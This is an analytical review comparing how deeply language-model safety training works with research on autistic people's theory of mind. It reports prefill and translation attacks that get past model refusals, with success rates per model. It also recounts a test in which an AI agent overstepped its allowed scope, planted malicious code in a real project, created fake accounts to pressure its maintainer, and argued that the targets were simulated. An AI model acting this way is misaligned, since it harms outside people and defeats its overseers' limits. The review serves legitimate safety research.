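Most tests of newer models measure only their behaviour. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) started the replies of several families of open models with harmful text of different lengths. With 25 tokens supplied, refusals fell from about 100% to below 10%, including in gpt-oss, the open model OpenAI released in 2025. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted longer openings but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. The researchers counted a refusal only if a phrase such as "I cannot" appeared in the next 50 tokens, so they would have missed replies that changed the subject or gave a harmless answer.

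In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) compared 32 open models. As a control, they added text encouraging the model to comply at the end of the user's request, which raised the rate of harmful output by at most 5.0 percentage points on average. Similar text at the start of the model's reply raised it by 34.6 points in models that reasoned before answering and by 41.4 points, a 3.4-fold increase, in models that did not. The encouraging words alone therefore can't explain the effect, much of which comes from the model treating them as something it has already said.

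Results for commercial models varied widely. These are the rates of harmful output on AdvBench, another standard set of harmful requests:

| Model | Ordinary request | Reply opening supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.8% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.5% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.7% | 59.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

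The services in this table handled the supplied text differently, so the results don't rank how deep each model's training goes. DeepSeek and Claude had a feature for continuing a supplied reply. The other services received the same text as an earlier message from the assistant, which they may not have treated as an unfinished reply. Grok also had a separate filter that returned an error. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest evidence against the pattern, because the model could continue the supplied text but usually refused.

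Even a clear pass can be hard to interpret, because some models detect that they didn't write the opening. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with harmless choices, such as between independent games and blockbusters. They found questions that a model answered consistently, then supplied text in its voice that favoured the other option. Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its original choice in 48.6% of cases when the supplied text was part of its reasoning. When the researchers asked afterwards, it identified between 9% and 35% of the opposing passages as not its own, depending on where the passages were placed, and it never mislabelled text it had written.

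Wang and colleagues found that recognising supplied text as foreign and resisting it were only weakly related. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether the model called the text foreign, while a clash with its preferences mainly affected whether it changed course. Resistance therefore probably reflects something about what the model tends to do, though a model might still abandon a harmful opening because it recognises the text as foreign, and continue a similar opening that it wrote itself.

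Openings taken from a model's own earlier output avoid the problem. *Self-ReSET* (2026) tested three open reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, by giving them anywhere from 50 tokens to all of their own unsafe reasoning. The models then responded safely only 2.8% to 17.9% of the time. These figures may overstate how weak the models are in general, because the test started from cases in which each model had already gone wrong.

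Divergence is commonly concentrated early in a reply, but some recent training methods produce a different pattern. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the request before it replies, and the divergence is spread over this assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains a model to reason about safety, found high divergence throughout the reasoning and the answer on safety data, but very low divergence on general data. By Young's argument, though, high divergence late in a reply isn't enough to show deep safety training, because the change might have nothing to do with harm.

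### Political neutrality in Llama 3.1

Researchers can look for an unchanged base in a model's internal activity as well as in its output probabilities. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with its aligned version, Instruct, to see what preference training does to political content. Tam trained a probe on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and found a direction in the model's activity that separated Republican from Democratic text. Both versions then completed 84 sentences, mostly on political, historical or scientific subjects.

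The base model often took a side. Given the start of a sentence about what the Heritage Foundation promotes, the model continued it in the conservative think tank's voice, while the Instruct model described the organisation and listed its positions. The base model's scores along the partisan direction had a range of 1.75, compared with 0.40 for the Instruct model.

Tam also broke the activity down into thousands of features and identified five that matched recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. Some of these were active in the base model on a few sentences, but none was active in the Instruct model on any of the 84. When Tam pushed the activity towards such features, the base model's text about government diversity programmes became hostile or supportive, while the Instruct model's text stayed balanced. Tam concluded that training had left the partisan structure in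 place but disconnected it from the output.

If that is right, political neutrality would be a close match for compensation. But the evidence that training left the partisan information unchanged is weak. Tam trained the probe only on the Instruct model and cautions in a footnote against reading the base model's scores as partisan. The study therefore shows that the aligned model contains partisan information, but not that this information is the same as before. Other results suggest that a lot changed. On average, only 28.3% of the features active on a given sentence were the same in both versions, and the Instruct model used 244 distinct features across all the sentences, compared with 706 in the base model.

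Adding a fixed quantity along a direction shifts the partisan score by the same amount in any model. The identical shifts that Tam's artificial pushes produced in both models therefore don't show what training preserved, although Tam takes them to mean that the Instruct model's internal representation still responds. Tam's earlier work on the Instruct model is better evidence, because amplifying the partisan direction could reverse the positions that the model took in its text. Some route from partisan structure to output therefore survives, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that training severed it.

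Even if the structure had survived perfectly, it would be the wrong kind of evidence for Prediction 4, which is about what a model tends to do, not what it knows. Tam's study also covers only one model, and it examines political balance, not refusal.

### Unchanged or only mostly unchanged

The main part of Prediction 4 holds for the refusal training in Llama-2 and early Gemma. Both models stayed close to their base models in the later parts of harmful answers, and supplying a few words brought back much of Llama-2's harmful output. Newer open models have also failed after harmful openings, which suggests that many of them are similar, though few studies of these failures compared the models with their base versions.

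Even in these models, training probably has some effect on the later tendency. Llama-2-7B-Chat still did somewhat better than its base model, and the difference that remains in Llama 3.1 seems to have some effect on safety. Similarly, in the 2018 study of adolescents, high compensators did slightly better with the triangles than low compensators, but the groups were too small to show whether that gap was real. The gap in the models is real, but it is hard to tell how much of it concerns harm.

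The behaviour of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't fit the prediction. Nobody outside the companies can measure how far these models diverge from their base models, because the base models aren't public. For open models, Young proposes a test that would show more than either measure alone. Researchers would give the base and aligned models the same harmful text and, at many points along it, record both the divergence and the probability of switching to a refusal. If the aligned model were no more likely than its base model to switch, its safety training would be shallow, however much else had changed.

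## Understanding shown when asked but not used unprompted

Psychologists test Prediction 2 by comparing explicit tasks, in which they ask people directly about a mental state, with spontaneous tasks, in which they ask no questions and record whether people use the same understanding.

### The false-belief video

The main spontaneous task in this research is a short video. A woman sits behind a screen with two windows and a box in front of each. In the practice trials, a puppet puts a ball in one box while she watches. The windows light up, a chime sounds, and she reaches through the window by that box to get the ball. Viewers learn that the chime means she is about to reach.

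In the test trial, the puppet again puts the ball in a box, but then a phone rings and the woman turns away. While she isn't looking, the puppet moves the ball to the other box and then takes it away, because a ball left there might attract the viewer's gaze. The woman turns back, the chime sounds, and an eye tracker records which window the viewer looks at. She should reach for the first box, where she last saw the ball, so a viewer who has worked out what she believes should look there.

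In *Mindblind eyes*, Senju, Southgate and colleagues (2009) showed the video to 19 adults with Asperger syndrome, now diagnosed as autism, and 17 non-autistic adults. The autistic adults did as well as the others on tasks that asked directly about mental states, but only the non-autistic adults' eye movements anticipated where the woman would reach. Senju and colleagues suggested that autistic adults may pass the explicit tasks through "compensatory learning".

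Each person in the study saw only one test trial, and a single glance is a noisy measure. There was also no matching trial in which the woman's belief was true, so it was hard to tell whether the autistic adults had trouble with false beliefs in particular or were just less inclined to predict what she would do.

### Repeated trials and true beliefs

In *Do autistic adults spontaneously reason about belief?* (2024), Ruihan Wu and colleagues designed a version that addressed both weaknesses. They showed 32 test trials each to 32 autistic and 30 non-autistic adults of similar age and IQ. None of these trials showed the woman reaching, so participants couldn't learn the right answer from the outcome.

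Her belief was true in half the trials. In one pair of trials, while she was turned away, the puppet either removed the object, which made her belief false, or put it back in the same box, which left it true. In another pair, the puppet moved the object to the other box either while she was turned away or after she had turned back.

The researchers scored each person's looking in the 4.8 seconds after the chime as

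score = (time on believed location − time on other location) / (time on both)

A score of 1 means that the person looked only where the woman thought the object was, and 0 means that they divided their time equally. The groups' average scores were as follows, with an asterisk where the group was significantly above chance:

| Trial | Non-autistic adults | Autistic adults |
|---|---|---|
| Practice, woman sees object hidden | 0.26* | 0.27* |
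| True belief, object put back in the same box | 0.32* | 0.14* |
| True belief, woman sees object moved | 0.22* | 0.18* |
| False belief, object removed | 0.19* | 0.07 |
| False belief, object moved to the other box | −0.10 | −0.06 |

The fourth row is the main test. Non-autistic adults scored 0.19, which means they spent roughly 60% of their looking time on the believed location. Autistic adults spent about 54%, which was not significantly different from an even split. With repetition, their scores still did not catch up to those of non-autistic adults.

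In the explicit task, participants read short stories and answered questions about what the characters were thinking or feeling. Autistic adults scored 13.3 out of 16 and non-autistic adults scored 13.6. Autistic adults took about 29 seconds to read and understand a story, and non-autistic adults took about 27. Neither difference was significant. The two groups also divided their attention similarly during the key events of the videos. Wu and colleagues concluded that autistic adults take in the same social cues but may not use them to update their idea of what someone else believes.

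However, the overall difference between the two groups' scores was just short of significance (p = .054), and it was not significantly larger for false beliefs than for true ones. The gap in average scores was 0.12 when the puppet removed the object and 0.18 in the matching true-belief trials. A specific difficulty with false beliefs should produce the opposite pattern. Wu and colleagues reply that following a true belief also takes some theory of mind. That would explain the gap in both kinds of trial, but it also makes the true-belief trials a less useful control.

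### Simpler explanations and failed replications

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has argued that the task may not measure theory of mind. On her account, the woman's turning head distracts non-autistic viewers, who then miss or forget what the puppet does next. They look at the first box because they themselves think the ball is still there. Autistic viewers are less distracted and know the ball has gone, but they are also less likely to predict people's actions.

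The eye-tracking data are evidence against the first part of Heyes's account. While the woman was turned away, both groups looked at the puppet more than eight times as long as at her head, so they probably didn't miss the move. They might still have forgotten it, which an eye tracker cannot detect. Autistic adults did predict the woman's actions in the practice and true-belief trials, which is evidence against the second part. But the account also implies that they should predict her actions less than non-autistic adults whether her belief is true or false, and the average scores lean that way.

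Another possibility is that viewers look at the last place the object was. In the original video, this would lead them to the wrong box, because the puppet moves the ball to the second box before removing it. Wu and colleagues left out that move to shorten the trials, so in their main test the object's last location was also its believed location. They point out that when the object ended up in the wrong box, viewers following this rule would have looked there, but neither group showed a significant bias towards it. The non-autistic adults leaned towards it, though (−0.10, p = .068).

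There is also doubt about how reliably non-autistic people pass the task. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, repeated the original procedure with 115 adults. Of the 54 included in the analysis, 36 looked first at the correct window, significantly more than chance. But the researchers had excluded 53% of the sample, mostly people who failed to anticipate the reach in practice or looked at neither window in the test. When they put back those who had failed only the practice trial, 46 out of 75 looked first at the correct window, which was not quite significant. Two-year-olds did not pass in either analysis. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, by a team that included two of the researchers who devised the task, also found no belief-based anticipation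 in 160 infants.

Kulke, Johannsen and Rakoczy (2019), in *Why can some implicit Theory of Mind tasks be replicated*, noticed that most replications of the version in which the ball disappears had succeeded only when the ball's last location was also where the woman believed it was. But in their own experiment, 75 adults looked at the believed location when it differed from the last one (0.38) and showed no significant preference when the two were the same (0.09). They also looked towards the ball's last location when the woman had watched it leave and had no reason to reach for it (0.30). Neither belief reasoning nor a rule of looking at the ball's last location fits all three results.

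A much larger project, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), found that the anticipatory looks of 703 adults did differ depending on whether a person knew something. Adults therefore seem to track what others know without being asked, though the project did not test false beliefs.

Studies of autistic people have been more consistent. Wu and colleagues cite several in which autistic children or adults did not anticipate actions based on false beliefs. In one, autistic and non-autistic adults no longer differed after they had seen the woman reach, but the autistic adults still did not perform above chance.

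The split between explicit and spontaneous tasks is therefore plausible as an average difference between groups, but the evidence for it is weaker than the title *Mindblind eyes* suggests, and weaker still for individuals. If the scores in the 2024 study were roughly bell-shaped, about three in ten non-autistic adults would have scored below zero and nearly six in ten autistic adults would have scored above it. The participants also had an average IQ of about 120, so the results may not apply to autistic people with an intellectual disability. The task does not measure whether someone cares about other people.

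### Models that recognise harm when asked

For Prediction 2 to hold, the models that continue harmful replies must also recognise them as harmful when asked. Zhang and colleagues tested this with harmful answers written by a deliberately misaligned model, which averaged more than 3,500 tokens. Given the first 500 tokens of an answer, Google's Gemma 2 9B refused to continue at most 1.3% of the time on each of four sets of harmful requests. When the researchers instead asked the model whether its previous response was harmful, this check stopped 95.0% to 99.2% of the same replies.

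On seven sets of ordinary problems, such as mathematics and programming, the same check stopped between 0.1% and 3.4% of replies, so the model was not just answering yes to a leading question. The check did worse on XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous. It stopped 20.6% of replies there, while the model refused 14.0% without it. The method also worked poorly with models that reason at length before answering.

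Models can also return to refusing without being asked about harm. A chatbot processes a conversation as one long text, with hidden markers showing where each turn begins. Zhang and colleagues interrupted the harmful replies, inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and let the model write up to 20 more tokens. Most of the well-aligned models then refused more than 95% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so even after 500 harmful tokens.

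According to the researchers, the model recognises the harm all along and the marker brings out this judgement. But the marker also returns the model to the start of a reply, where safety training has the most effect. The harmful text is then an earlier part of the conversation that the model can react to, rather than a sentence it has to finish. The marker may therefore work by recreating the situation in which the model learned to refuse, and the model may assess the harm only at that point.

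### What a probe can show

Zhang and colleagues trained probes on the models' internal activity to look for the judgement there. They sampled about 30,000 harmful and harmless conversations every 25 tokens, which gave 600,000 training examples. At each point they inserted the assistant marker and recorded the model's activity there. A simple classifier trained on these recordings told harmful from harmless text with more than 99.5% accuracy in every model family tested. It also stopped nearly 100% of harmful replies of up to 2,500 tokens from datasets it had not been trained on.

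Probes did much worse on the last token the model had written. In Llama 3.1 8B, as the reply got longer, the two kinds of text became harder to separate at that token but easier to separate at the inserted marker. A model computes new activity for every token it reads, including the marker, so the marker may have caused the model to form an assessment that it had not made while writing. If so, inserting the marker is more like asking the model a question than observing it undisturbed, and the 99.5% figure should be grouped with the results from the explicit tasks.

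Even a probe on undisturbed activity would not show that the model uses what the probe finds. Suppose two numbers, a and b, describe a model's activity at some token, where a is 1 for harmful text and 0 for harmless text, and b represents the topic. A probe that reads a will be right every time. But if the later parts of the network choose the next token using only b, changing a from 1 to 0 will not change the reply. The probe's accuracy depends only on how closely a matches the researchers' labels.

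To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes. Tam did this by amplifying the partisan direction in Llama 3.1. Inserting a marker is a less specific intervention because it also signals the start of a new turn. When the probe stops a reply, a separate program, not the model, is acting on the information.

In a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, reinserting the marker restored refusals less reliably than in better-aligned models. Yet the probe could still use the model's activity to distinguish harmful from harmless text with nearly 100% success, even at the point where replies begin. This distinction in the model's activity often didn't lead to a refusal.

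### The attack in the AISI test

With chatbots, the harm is usually in the user's request. An agent, a model that carries out long tasks with tools, may also choose a harmful method for a permitted goal. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

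In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that this caused no real-world harm. During the attack, the model described its targets as simulated characters, so it might simply have been mistaken about whether they were real.

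To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the attack in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). On long tasks, a model periodically works from a summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

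The added information changed the model's answers but not its actions. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The result depended partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what models said and what they did was clear in just three: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

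Only Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. Its restraint is consistent with using its judgement unprompted, but it was also more likely to mention in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its alignment. A model that suspects such a test has, in a sense, already been prompted to think about right and wrong. The same problem affects a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Opus 5.5 in none. When the two Opus models held back, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, whereas Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. However, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer models did so much more often.

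### Missing inferences and unused information

In the clinical account, an autistic adult watching the video sees the woman turn away and the ball move, but doesn't spontaneously infer that she now has a false belief. A direct question gives the person a reason to work it out, perhaps by a more deliberate route. By contrast, if the models work as Zhang and colleagues suggest, the information that a reply is harmful is already present in the model but fails to control what it writes next.

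Much of the evidence on models fits either description. A model that assessed harm only when asked would also continue a harmful reply and then admit that it was harmful. Given the extra facts about the maintainer, it would also change its answers but not its actions, as Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues found that only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. In the other runs, the models may never have considered such harm, though written reasoning doesn't record everything a model computes.

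The DeepSeek result is better evidence that information can be present without controlling the output. So are the runs in which a model raised the possibility of harm and attacked anyway. In these runs, the model often then said that the targets were simulated. Mythos 5, for instance, inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, but human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training to complete tasks causes it. Nothing in the false-belief research corresponds to this. The autistic participants had no goal that a correct inference would have interfered with, and there is no sign that they made the inference and then dismissed it.

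If the inference is missing, a well-timed question might be enough to prompt it, as it was for Gemma 2. If the model has already considered the harm and dismissed it with an invalid argument, asking again during the task may only produce another one. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 described the maintainer as simulated more often as the task went on, without evidence to justify the change.

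Prediction 2 correctly describes the behaviour of several models. Gemma 2 and Mythos 5 both judged material harmful when asked, as the prediction requires, but usually went ahead with the same material when nobody asked. Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, and the reasons are still unclear. In autistic adults, group averages moderately support the prediction, but direct comparisons between groups provide little support.

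Even where the prediction holds, it is weak evidence of compensation, because people who are not compensating can show the same gap. When the object ended up in the other box, the non-autistic adults in the 2024 study did not look where the woman thought it was either, though few of them would have had trouble saying what she believed. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the effort of setting aside one's own knowledge of where the object is. A gap between what someone can work out and what guides their behaviour may therefore mean only that the task was demanding. The same may be true of a model in the middle of a long hacking challenge.

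## Taught skills in situations that were not taught

Prediction 1 is easiest to test when researchers know exactly what they taught. Psychologists have taught theory of mind to autistic children in randomised trials and then looked for improvement outside the lessons. A few experiments on language models control the training in the same way. Many more compare refusals in ordinary English chat with refusals in other languages, other wordings and tasks where the model uses tools.

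### Teaching theory of mind

Hadwin and colleagues (1996), in *Can we teach children with autism to understand emotions, belief, or pretence?*, taught autistic children about mental states, and the children learned to pass tests of emotion and belief. They also passed tests that had the same structure but used new materials, both immediately after the lessons and two months later. They did no better in areas the lessons had not covered, and they did not engage in more spontaneous pretend play. Hadwin and colleagues concluded that the children might be passing the tests by following rules, without understanding the concepts.

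A second paper on the same trial, *Does teaching theory of mind have an effect* (1997), examined how the children talked. The teaching had not noticeably improved their ability to expand on a conversation, and they used words for mental states no more often than before.

Begeer, Gevers and colleagues (2011), in *Theory of Mind training in children with autism*, tested a 16-week course with 40 children aged 8 to 13 with IQs in the normal range. Compared with untreated children, those who took the course improved in their conceptual understanding of theory of mind. Their more elementary understanding, self-reported empathy and parent-reported social behaviour did not improve.

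Both trials fit Prediction 1 because the gains appeared in tests that resembled the lessons. But a trial that splits 40 children into two groups can usually detect only a large improvement, so a lack of change in everyday behaviour is weak evidence that the skill failed to transfer.

Fletcher-Watson, McConnell and colleagues (2014), in *Interventions based on the Theory of Mind cognitive model*, reviewed 22 randomised trials with 695 participants for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. Some of the trials taught theory of mind itself, and others taught related skills such as recognising emotions or imitating people. The reviewers graded the evidence as follows:

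| Outcome | Trials | Results | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication symptoms | 3 | Two found improvement; one found no effect on conversation | Very low |
| Social interaction | 11 | Mixed; fewer than half found improvement | Low |
| General communication, such as vocabulary | 4 | Mixed | Very low |
| Theory of mind | 4 | Two found some improvement, one found none and one found a decline at follow-up | Very low |

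"Low" means further research is likely to change the estimate, and "very low" means the reviewers are very uncertain about it. These grades apply to both the disappointing and the encouraging results.

The review also allows a rough comparison between a familiar and a less familiar setting. Several trials taught joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and know that they are doing so. In two trials with 88 children, therapist-led teaching increased joint attention during play and other interaction with an adult by 0.55 points (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.99). In three trials with 92 children that used a standardised assessment instead, the increase was 0.23 points (−0.48 to 0.94). The skill may have weakened in the less familiar setting of the assessment, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. Fletcher-Watson and colleagues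 concluded that autistic people can learn theory of mind or its precursors to some extent, but that there is little evidence that the skills last, carry over to other settings or help related skills develop.

They also found that few trials had adequately blinded the participants and staff, and that in some trials the assessors probably knew which children had received the teaching. Assessors who know this may see improvement because they hope for it.

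### Larger trials and better blinding

Begeer, Howlin and colleagues (2015), in *Effects and Moderators of a Short Theory of Mind Intervention*, tested a shorter course with 97 children. The children's understanding of theory of mind improved, and their parents reported more everyday behaviour that depends on theory of mind and fewer autistic traits. But neither parents nor teachers reported better social behaviour in general.

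The parents knew which behaviours the course was meant to improve, because they attended two sessions about it and heard a summary of each lesson. They reported the most improvement in those behaviours, which could mean that the skills transferred only to those behaviours or that the parents were looking for improvement there.

Holopainen, de Veld and colleagues (2018), in *Does Theory of Mind Training Enhance Empathy in Autism?*, avoided this problem by filming 135 children from the same project. Eight weekly one-hour lessons on topics such as emotions, false beliefs and humour were given to 72 of them, while the other 63 waited. Before and after the course, during breaks between other tests, an experimenter told each child they were looking forward to the next day and, at another point, suddenly looked past the child and said "Huh?!" Two raters scored the child's responses from 1 (none,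 or an irrelevant one) to 5 (an empathic remark), without knowing which group the child was in or whether the recording came from before or after the course.

This is close to an ideal test of Prediction 1, because nobody told the children that their empathy was being assessed. The trained group's average score rose from 3.34 to 3.60, while the waiting group's fell from 3.47 to 3.42. These changes differed significantly, but the two groups' scores after the course did not (p = .115). The researchers had filled in a few missing scores by copying the child's score from the other event. Without those children, the effect was no longer significant (p = .11).

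Both groups improved by about the same amount for surprise, but for excitement the trained group rose from 3.29 to 3.57 while the waiting group fell from 3.62 to 3.51. Most of this apparent benefit came from the trained children starting lower and catching up. They might have improved somewhat without lessons, since unusually low scores tend to rise on a second measurement. The trial therefore gives limited evidence that the training carried over to unprompted behaviour.

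However, Adibsereshki and colleagues (2015), in *The Effectiveness of Theory of Mind Training On the Social Skills*, found that trained children had better social skills than untrained ones. According to a later review, *School‐based mental health and psychosocial support interventions for children and adolescents* (2025), teachers gave the trained children an average rating of 29.08 after five weeks of individual lessons, compared with 24.08 for the others. Teachers in the 2015 trial by Begeer and colleagues saw no such improvement.

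The best evidence of transfer comes from teaching younger autistic children to communicate. Carruthers, Pickles and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond intervention into daily life*, found nine randomised trials in which the children had learned the target skill and the researchers had checked whether it generalised. In eight of them, at least some of the skill carried over to other people, places or activities, though even a small amount of transfer counted. *Combined social communication therapy at home and in education*, a large later trial, describes the evidence for wider effects as much thinner than the evidence for effects close to the treatment.

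Often nobody has checked whether people can use a taught skill in situations that were not taught. *Ins and Outs of Applied Behavior Analysis (ABA) Intervention*, a review of behavioural teaching methods, found that most participants mastered what they were taught, but almost none of the studies tested the skill in natural settings or tested it again later.

### General ability reaches further than safety training

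The usual explanation for language models' failures in unfamiliar situations is mismatched generalisation, an idea that *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) credits to Wei and colleagues. A model learns language and reasoning from an enormous range of text, so these abilities work in many situations. It learns refusal from far fewer examples. The model may therefore understand a dangerous request in an unusual form but not have learned to refuse it.

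Slutzky, Slor and colleagues tested this in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), using models they trained themselves. They trained two copies of a small Llama 3.2 model to imitate GPT-5.2 as it managed customer records in a simulated web browser. GPT-5.2 worked under safety rules when teaching the first copy, such as warning the user about an invalid email address before continuing, and without them when teaching the second. On the training tasks, the two copies matched their teachers about equally well, with errors of 16.5 and 15.8. On new tasks, the error was 25.9 for the copy with the safe teacher and 16.9 for the other.

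The ability to do the task thus carried over almost intact while the safe way of doing it did not, as mismatched generalisation predicts. (The error measures how far a copy's output was from its teacher's, so it does not show how often the copy did something unsafe.) But both copies had the same set of training tasks, so a shortage of safety examples is not an obvious explanation. Slutzky and colleagues suggest that the safe way to do a task depends more delicately on the details of the task. For a simple class of control systems, they compare how sharply the best action can change when the task changes slightly. If L is the maximum rate of change, they prove that

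L(with safety requirements) ≥ c × L(without them)

where c depends on the system and can be as large as one likes. In some systems c is below 1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that safety is harder there, although in their simulations L was always larger with the safety requirements. If they are right, safe behaviour could transfer badly even when a model has learned it as deeply as everything else.

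### Other languages

Researchers have used translation to test whether refusals generalise. According to *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), Yong and colleagues found that translating requests into languages with little training text could get past GPT-4's safeguards, and Deng and colleagues reported similar results.

The gap is often smaller in more recent evaluations. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by government AI institutes from several countries. The institutes gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, requests in ten languages, and people who knew the languages judged whether the replies were acceptable. The models usually did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but all languages stayed within about 10 to 15% of English. Safeguards were weakest against prompts designed to override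 the model's instructions. At least one model gave acceptable replies to these prompts only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

The pattern only partly matches distance from English training data. Mandarin and Japanese lagged behind English even though models are trained on plenty of text in both. On privacy, English did worse than other languages, trailing the best of them by about 8% in one model and 14% in the other. Some failures in Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili were gibberish or invented facts, which suggests that the model had trouble with the language itself, so they don't count as evidence for Prediction 1.

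*AfriGuard* (2026) found that models refused the same unsafe prompts less often in ten African languages than in English. The size of the gap depended on the program used to identify refusals, because a program that could read longer replies found more refusals. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) varied which parts of a prompt were in another language. Across four models, the estimated effects on refusals ranged from 0.5 to 13.7 percentage points for Spanish and from −0.5 to 5.3 for Chinese. Only the largest effect, for Mistral in Spanish, remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

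*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that in Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and Indian languages, the internal activity that registers harm and the activity that produces a refusal point in unrelated directions at every layer. The model could therefore register that a request in a given language is harmful without refusing it.

### From words to actions

Giving the model tools is a larger change, because the model can then do harm directly. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote matched versions of requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. In one version the model could only reply in words, and in another it could also call tools for actions such as retrieving a patient's record or changing a student's grade. A program marked a call as unsafe if it broke a fixed rule, for example by leaving a required authorisation blank.

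Their main measure counts only requests that the model refused in chat:

divergence = (refused in chat and unsafe with tools) / (refused in chat)

Each model received 384 harmful requests. If refusals carried over perfectly, no model would make an unsafe call on a request it had refused in chat. The last column below shows how often each model made an unsafe call on requests it had not refused in chat, calculated from the overall rates in the paper.

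| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat (divergence) | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 14% |

Refusals in chat partly carried over to tool use. All five models made fewer unsafe calls on the requests they had refused, but the difference was small in Qwen3. Command R's figures were low, but it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

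Gupta and colleagues also measured activity along an internal direction associated with refusal. Adding tools lowered this activity in four of the five models, and lower activity predicted unsafe tool calls in all five. Restoring the activity to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model stopped calling any tool. The process behind chat refusals therefore seems to affect actions too, but more weakly.

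However, the chat versions of the requests didn't mention tools, while the others named the tools to use, so the wording may have caused some of the difference. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested this in six commercial and open models by either naming the tools or describing only the goal. The wording didn't significantly change how often five of the models made forbidden calls. In GPT-5.2, naming the tools lowered the share of safe runs by 10 percentage points.

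Even with explicit safety instructions, models in the same experiment made a forbidden call and then refused in their final message in 219 runs. When the instructions encouraged GPT-5.2 to use tools, 211 of its 266 refusals came with such a call. In 167 of the 219 runs, the model made just one forbidden call, which is hard to explain as exploration, though some models may have looked up the data first and refused only after seeing it.

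Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden calls in 80% of runs under neutral instructions, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. Cartagena and Teixeira attribute this mostly to the model avoiding tools, since it made no calls at all in 74% of runs. That may be too harsh, because in most of their test domains any call to a tool that accessed data counted as forbidden, so a model that successfully refused would also have made no calls.

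Reminders helped in both experiments. Extra safety instructions cut Gemma 3's divergence from 25% to 3% and raised GPT-5.2's share of safe runs from 31% to 73%. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found a similar effect in models that also process images. These models refused less when they used tools, partly because the original request became less prominent as results accumulated. Showing the request and image again just before the final answer restored some of the refusals. These failures partly resemble those under Prediction 2, where a model doesn't use its understanding until prompted.

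### A case of good transfer

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) shows that safe behaviour can transfer well. Shen trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on tasks in which it could get more work done by breaking a rule, for instance by using an outside service more often than its instructions allowed. As in the AISI incident, the goal was permitted and only the method could be wrong. Shen rewarded one copy of the model only for the work it did, and gave another copy the same reward minus a fixed penalty if it broke a rule at any point.

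With a restricted allowance, the original model completed 72.9% of its attempts without a violation, compared with 25.0% for the copy trained only on reward and 91.7% for the copy trained with the penalty. When the instructions allowed more use, the penalty-trained copy made use of the larger allowance in 93.8% of attempts, without violations, so it had not simply learned to use the service less.

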